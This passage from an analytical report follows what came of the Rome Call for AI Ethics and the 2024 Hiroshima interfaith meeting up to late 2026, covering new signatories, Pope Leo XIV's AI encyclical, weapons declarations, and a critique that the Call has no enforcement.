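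A Buddhist version of the rule is more directly relevant to autonomous weapons. In a column on the war in Ukraine in the same November newsletter, a priest from Kuonji temple on Mount Minobu quoted a verse from the *Dhammapada*, an early collection of the Buddha's sayings. The verse tells people to put themselves in the other's place and neither kill nor cause others to kill, because all living things fear violence and hold life dear. By that standard, a commander who sends out a machine to find its own targets remains responsible for the deaths.

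The priest also said he was troubled that the head of the Russian Orthodox Church was giving the invasion of Ukraine a religious justification. Christian scripture contains the Golden Rule, so sharing that rule does not stop religious leaders from supporting wars. The Appeal makes demands of the international community but none of religious leaders who bless one side in a war.

The appeal makes three demands. The first is that governments settle their differences peacefully, so that all armed conflicts stop immediately. The second is an end to the use of all means of mass destruction, above all nuclear weapons, and their total abolition. The third is a worldwide commitment to use AI only for the good of humanity and to avoid using it "to harm or destroy life".

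Francis wanted governments to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", and wrote that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Catholic News Service understood this as asking the participants to push for a ban together. But they had already adopted their Appeal by the time Paglia read his message. In the Appeal, they asked the United Nations and the countries concerned to take "the steps necessary", but did not ask for a ban on these weapons by name or propose a treaty or a deadline.

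Hardly any military power could accept the third demand if it read it literally. Avoiding all use of AI to harm life would rule out software that helps analysts find targets, and drones whose operators approve every strike. That goes well beyond the ban Francis called for, which was about machines that choose to kill.

The drafters wrote the Appeal on behalf of religious leaders "along with" representatives of business and others, and issued it in the name of "all of us who came together". Neither they nor Religions for Peace Japan recorded who took part in the unanimous vote. If Microsoft's representatives did, they endorsed a rule that would restrict what the company's military customers, including the Pentagon, could do with its technology.

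## What the organisers, companies and the Vatican did next, to November 2026

The Hiroshima meeting led to little public activity in its first year. Religions for Peace Japan raised the subject with Kishida in August 2024 and held its online discussion in October, but the RenAIssance Foundation posted no press release about the Call between 12 July 2024 and 13 June 2025. Pope Francis died in April 2025, the cardinals elected Leo XIV in May, and Renzo Pegoraro, a bioethicist, succeeded Paglia as president of the Academy.

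### New signatories

Qualcomm, an American company that makes chips for many of the world's smartphones, signed the Rome Call on 13 June 2025. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, as saying that the Call "complements our Responsible AI Principles". Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, signed on 27 October. The foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles, as speaking of "deepening" a commitment the company already had. Neither executive said his company would do anything differently.

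Neither of them mentioned Hiroshima, and nothing in the releases suggests that the meeting led their companies to sign. But the Foundation did make use of the meeting in both releases, which count representatives of all the world's main religions among the earlier signatories. That claim would have been false before July 2024, when the only religious signatories were Christian, Jewish and Muslim. A new corporate signatory now appears alongside all of them, which probably helps its reputation more than signing helped Microsoft and IBM in 2020, when the only religious signatory was Catholic.

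At least five smaller organisations also joined, and the RenAIssance Foundation added them to the Call's website between October 2025 and January 2026. They include a Catholic girls' school in Dallas and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, which represents Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, a senior Shia jurist in Najaf, Iraq, among Muslims in North America. The association broadened the Call's Muslim support, since the Abu Dhabi Forum, which signed in 2023, is Sunni.

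The endorsement by Sistani's North American representatives may also have more influence than most religious signatures. Practising Shia Muslims traditionally choose a senior jurist and follow his rulings, so Sistani has an authority over his followers that the president of a Buddhist federation does not have. But the endorsement is not a ruling, and no Shia Muslim has to act on it.

In Rome in 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders, including evangelicals, signed a statement on keeping AI under human control that was separate from the Rome Call, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

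The Hiroshima signatories' later activities are hard to trace. In November 2026 the front page of the Call's website listed seven news items from after the meeting, none of them about the Buddhist, Shinto, Sikh or Bahá'í signatories, Religions for Peace Japan or the Chief Rabbinate's commission. They may well have been active in their own communities in ways the Foundation did not report, as Religions for Peace Japan was in the autumn of 2024.

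### The University for Peace

In 2026 the Foundation moved into teaching and research through a three-year agreement with the University for Peace, a graduate school in Costa Rica that the UN General Assembly founded in 1980. The agreement took effect on 1 February. According to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026), the two will work together on postgraduate courses, conferences and publications, and exchange researchers and students. Each programme needs a separate agreement. Ciucci, who presented the agreement with the University in Rome on 14 March, also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and dialogue between cultures and religions.

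The Hiroshima meeting probably had some influence on the agreement, although the Foundation's account of the agreement does not mention Hiroshima. Ciucci helped coordinate the meeting, the agreement combines the same subjects, and the 2020 text had barely touched on peace.

The university's Rome office, the Academy and the Pontifical Lateran University then organised AI4Peace, a symposium on AI and conflict that opened in Rome on 21 September 2026. In *AI4Peace 2026*, the RenAIssance Foundation had invited academics to submit papers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Vatican is turning its AI campaign into permanent machinery this week*, described the symposium as the first of a series to be held every two years. The organisers planned to found a permanent AI4Peace International Association at its close.

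The event resembled the Hiroshima meeting in name and subject, but none of the speakers Stanciuc lists is a religious leader. They are the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the writer Jeremy Rifkin and the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy.

### The encyclical and the Vatican's commission

Leo made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter of authoritative papal teaching, titled *Magnifica Humanitas* and published on 25 May 2026. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), emphasises his demand that AI be "disarmed". The demand covers weapons and also the use of AI to exclude people, control them or put profit first.

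On the day the encyclical came out, Pegoraro presented it as support for the Academy's earlier work, telling a conference in Rome that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). His claim seems fair for the Call's principle of responsibility. Leo XIV gave a reason for that principle in a speech that October to a meeting the Academy organised, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He opposed proposals to grant AI systems rights or legal personality because they could hide human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity".

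Leo went well beyond the Call on data ownership. Stanciuc reports that he did not want data to remain entirely in private hands and asked for it to be treated as a common good. He also wanted lawmakers to set age limits for children and make platforms accountable. His proposal to share ownership of data is the nearest thing to a reply to Murakami's worry, in the October 2024 discussion, that AI is the start of a new structure of domination. But the companies that signed the Call did not agree to any of this, and an encyclical does not legally bind them.

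The Vatican announced a new commission on AI nine days before the encyclical appeared. The Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) records that Leo approved it on 3 May. Its seven members are Vatican bodies, including the Academy. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions, coordinates the commission for its first year, according to the dicastery's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Cardinal Michael Czerny leads that work.

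The commission's main job is to get these bodies to share information about their AI projects, including policies on how the Holy See uses AI. It also supports local churches and consults outside experts. Other religions have no seat on it, and its mandate does not include checking whether Microsoft or anyone else keeps to the Call. The encyclical reached other religions through Religions for Peace.

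### Religions for Peace and the Abu Dhabi Forum

Religions for Peace, the international network to which the Japanese organiser belongs, cited the 2024 meeting in *Forging Paths for Shared Sacred Flourishing* (2026), a discussion paper for its council, which met in Mauritius from 23 to 25 June. The paper draws on the encyclical for its warnings about AI in war. A box at the end credits "11 world religions" with convening the July 2024 meeting and lists the six principles, mostly in their short version.

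The paper connects the principles with autonomous weapons, which the Call never mentions. One question for delegates is what "meaningful human control" requires when machines take part in decisions to kill. The six principles do not answer it, because a weapon could be transparent, reliable and secure, have a named officer responsible for it, and still choose its own targets. The Hiroshima Appeal addressed that problem, but the box omits the Appeal.

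The box also defines algorethics as "the ethical use of AI", which leaves out the design stage. This definition is closer to Tomatsu's remarks in Hiroshima about the purposes people use AI for. The paper's hoped-for results were more dialogue, awareness and recognition of religious leaders' role, and ideas about working together, but it contained no request for members to commit to anything.

Religions for Peace (2026) took a more practical step at the same meeting, announcing that the Abu Dhabi Forum would host its next World Assembly in Abu Dhabi. Aletihad gives the date as December 2027. More than 1,000 religious leaders are due to elect the network's leadership and revise its rules, partly in response to AI. Any new rules would bind only Religions for Peace, but that would still be more than the Call has required of a religious organisation. The announcement does not mention Hiroshima.

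The Forum also renewed its work with the Academy in June 2026, when Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah met Pegoraro at the Vatican to discuss research, education, leadership training and international dialogue. Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026) cites a meeting at the Vatican as an example of those the Forum had helped organise, but does not mention Hiroshima.

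On 16 November the two organisations signed a memorandum of understanding in Abu Dhabi. The RenAIssance Foundation says its purpose is closer cooperation on the ethical challenges of AI, centred on dialogue between religions. The two had already signed a memorandum in May 2023, so although the Foundation calls this a new partnership, it is better understood as continuing a relationship that began before the Hiroshima event and included it. The Japanese and Israeli organisers are not parties to the new memorandum.

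### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

Two years after the Hiroshima Appeal called for peace and disarmament, the Religions for Peace paper reported that states were spending more than $2.7 trillion a year on their armed forces. It also said that important arms-control treaties had collapsed or stalled, and that nuclear modernisation and testing were speeding up.

The most prominent later event on the Appeal's nuclear theme was a two-day assembly that the Vatican hosted in July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. The more than 200 participants included 30 Nobel laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers. On 16 July, participants signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons at Rome's city hall. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) traces the event to Leo's encyclical. Nothing indicates that the declaration grew out of the Appeal.

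The declaration is more precise than the Appeal on nuclear risk. The Appeal warned about governments handing the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. According to Religion Watch, the declaration's signatories were also concerned about AI that shortens the time for human judgement in a crisis, or pushes that judgement aside. This includes a president with only minutes to judge a machine's warning, a case the Appeal left out. They also warned that AI could help attackers break into important systems, and that false information could destroy the trust that arms control depends on.

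Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, argued at the assembly that growing reliance on automated systems "profoundly changes" how armed forces plan and carry out operations, even if a person officially has the last word. IPS's *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* (2026) reports her examples: one operator might supervise hundreds of drones, and a system's recommendations may reflect biased or altered data. An operator with hundreds of drones could not examine each target carefully, even if every strike needed approval.

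The declaration was less absolute than the Appeal, which called for total abolition. IPS says the declaration called for international cooperation, global governance of AI and continued efforts towards nuclear disarmament. *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) quotes its line that "we must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear". Kathpress's *"Römische Friedenserklärung" zu KI und Atomwaffen unterzeichnet* reports a firmer statement from Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the Pope's vicar for Rome, who said that no machine may make decisions on which humanity's survival depends.

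Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought the Vatican could bring together people whom perhaps nobody else could. He said he might reach a million people, while the Pope could reach two billion. His claim about audience size is easier to defend than the claim, made after Hiroshima, that the signatories represented most of humanity.

According to ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, the declaration's full title also mentions autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty that nearly all the others want. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026.

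They had not done so by 30 October 2026, when Leo spoke to the Academy's meeting. He urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban. He also wanted human control over decisions on life, liberty and the use of force to be "effective, informed and responsible". The word "informed" matters because a person who approves a strike without knowing why the software chose the target has only formal control. Like Francis in 2024, Leo explicitly called for a ban, which the Hiroshima Appeal had not done.

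### Principles without enforcement

In the same speech, Leo said that people already know many of the principles that should guide AI but lack institutions able to put them into practice. He asked for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that others can examine and challenge a decision and get a remedy for harm. He thought this was perhaps the most urgent challenge.

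The Call provides none of this. If a bank uses a signatory's software to refuse someone a loan and will not give the reasons, the applicant can point to the principle of transparency, but the Call has no body to hear a complaint and no power to order an explanation or compensation. The Abrahamic leaders had already agreed in January 2023 that voluntary regulation was insufficient.

This problem is worse because the benefits of signing come first. On the day it signs, a company gets a ceremony at the Vatican, praise from an archbishop and a place beside the world's religions. It gives something up only if it later changes a product or turns away a customer, and nobody outside the company checks whether it does. A careless company therefore has as much reason to sign as a careful one, and the public cannot use a signature to tell them apart.

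At the Salesforce signing, Pegoraro replied that the Call was "not just a matter of stating abstract ethical principles" but was about putting ethics into practice. He argued that large companies have the money and expertise to find concrete solutions and can build ethics in from the design stage. This is a good reason to involve companies like Salesforce, but there is little published evidence that they do what he hopes.

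Qualcomm comes closest to a relevant practice. According to its *Responsible AI*, it works with the company Truepic on technology that certifies the origin of images and other media, including a digital mark for AI-generated content. The Hiroshima Addendum calls for this kind of provenance record. But Qualcomm had announced such work by 2023, before it signed the Call and before the Addendum existed, so neither can have prompted it.

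Salesforce's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appeared in April, six months before the company signed the Call, under the G7's separate scheme. Like the Call, that scheme is voluntary, but companies answer set questions about how they identify and reduce risks, and anyone can read and compare the answers. Under the Call's own rules, organisations are asked to report on what they have done, yet its website has sections for speeches, photographs and videos but none for these reports. Publishing them would be an easy improvement and would not require a regulator.

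Ciucci defended the Call more modestly in March 2026. He presented it as a method of dialogue as well as a statement of principles, and said that institutions, universities, religious communities and technology companies need places where they can "truly engage with one another". The record supports him better than it supports Pegoraro. Jewish and Muslim organisers worked together in Hiroshima during the war in Gaza, and company executives listened there to people they might never otherwise have met. But dialogue does not fulfil the companies' signed undertaking to follow the six principles.
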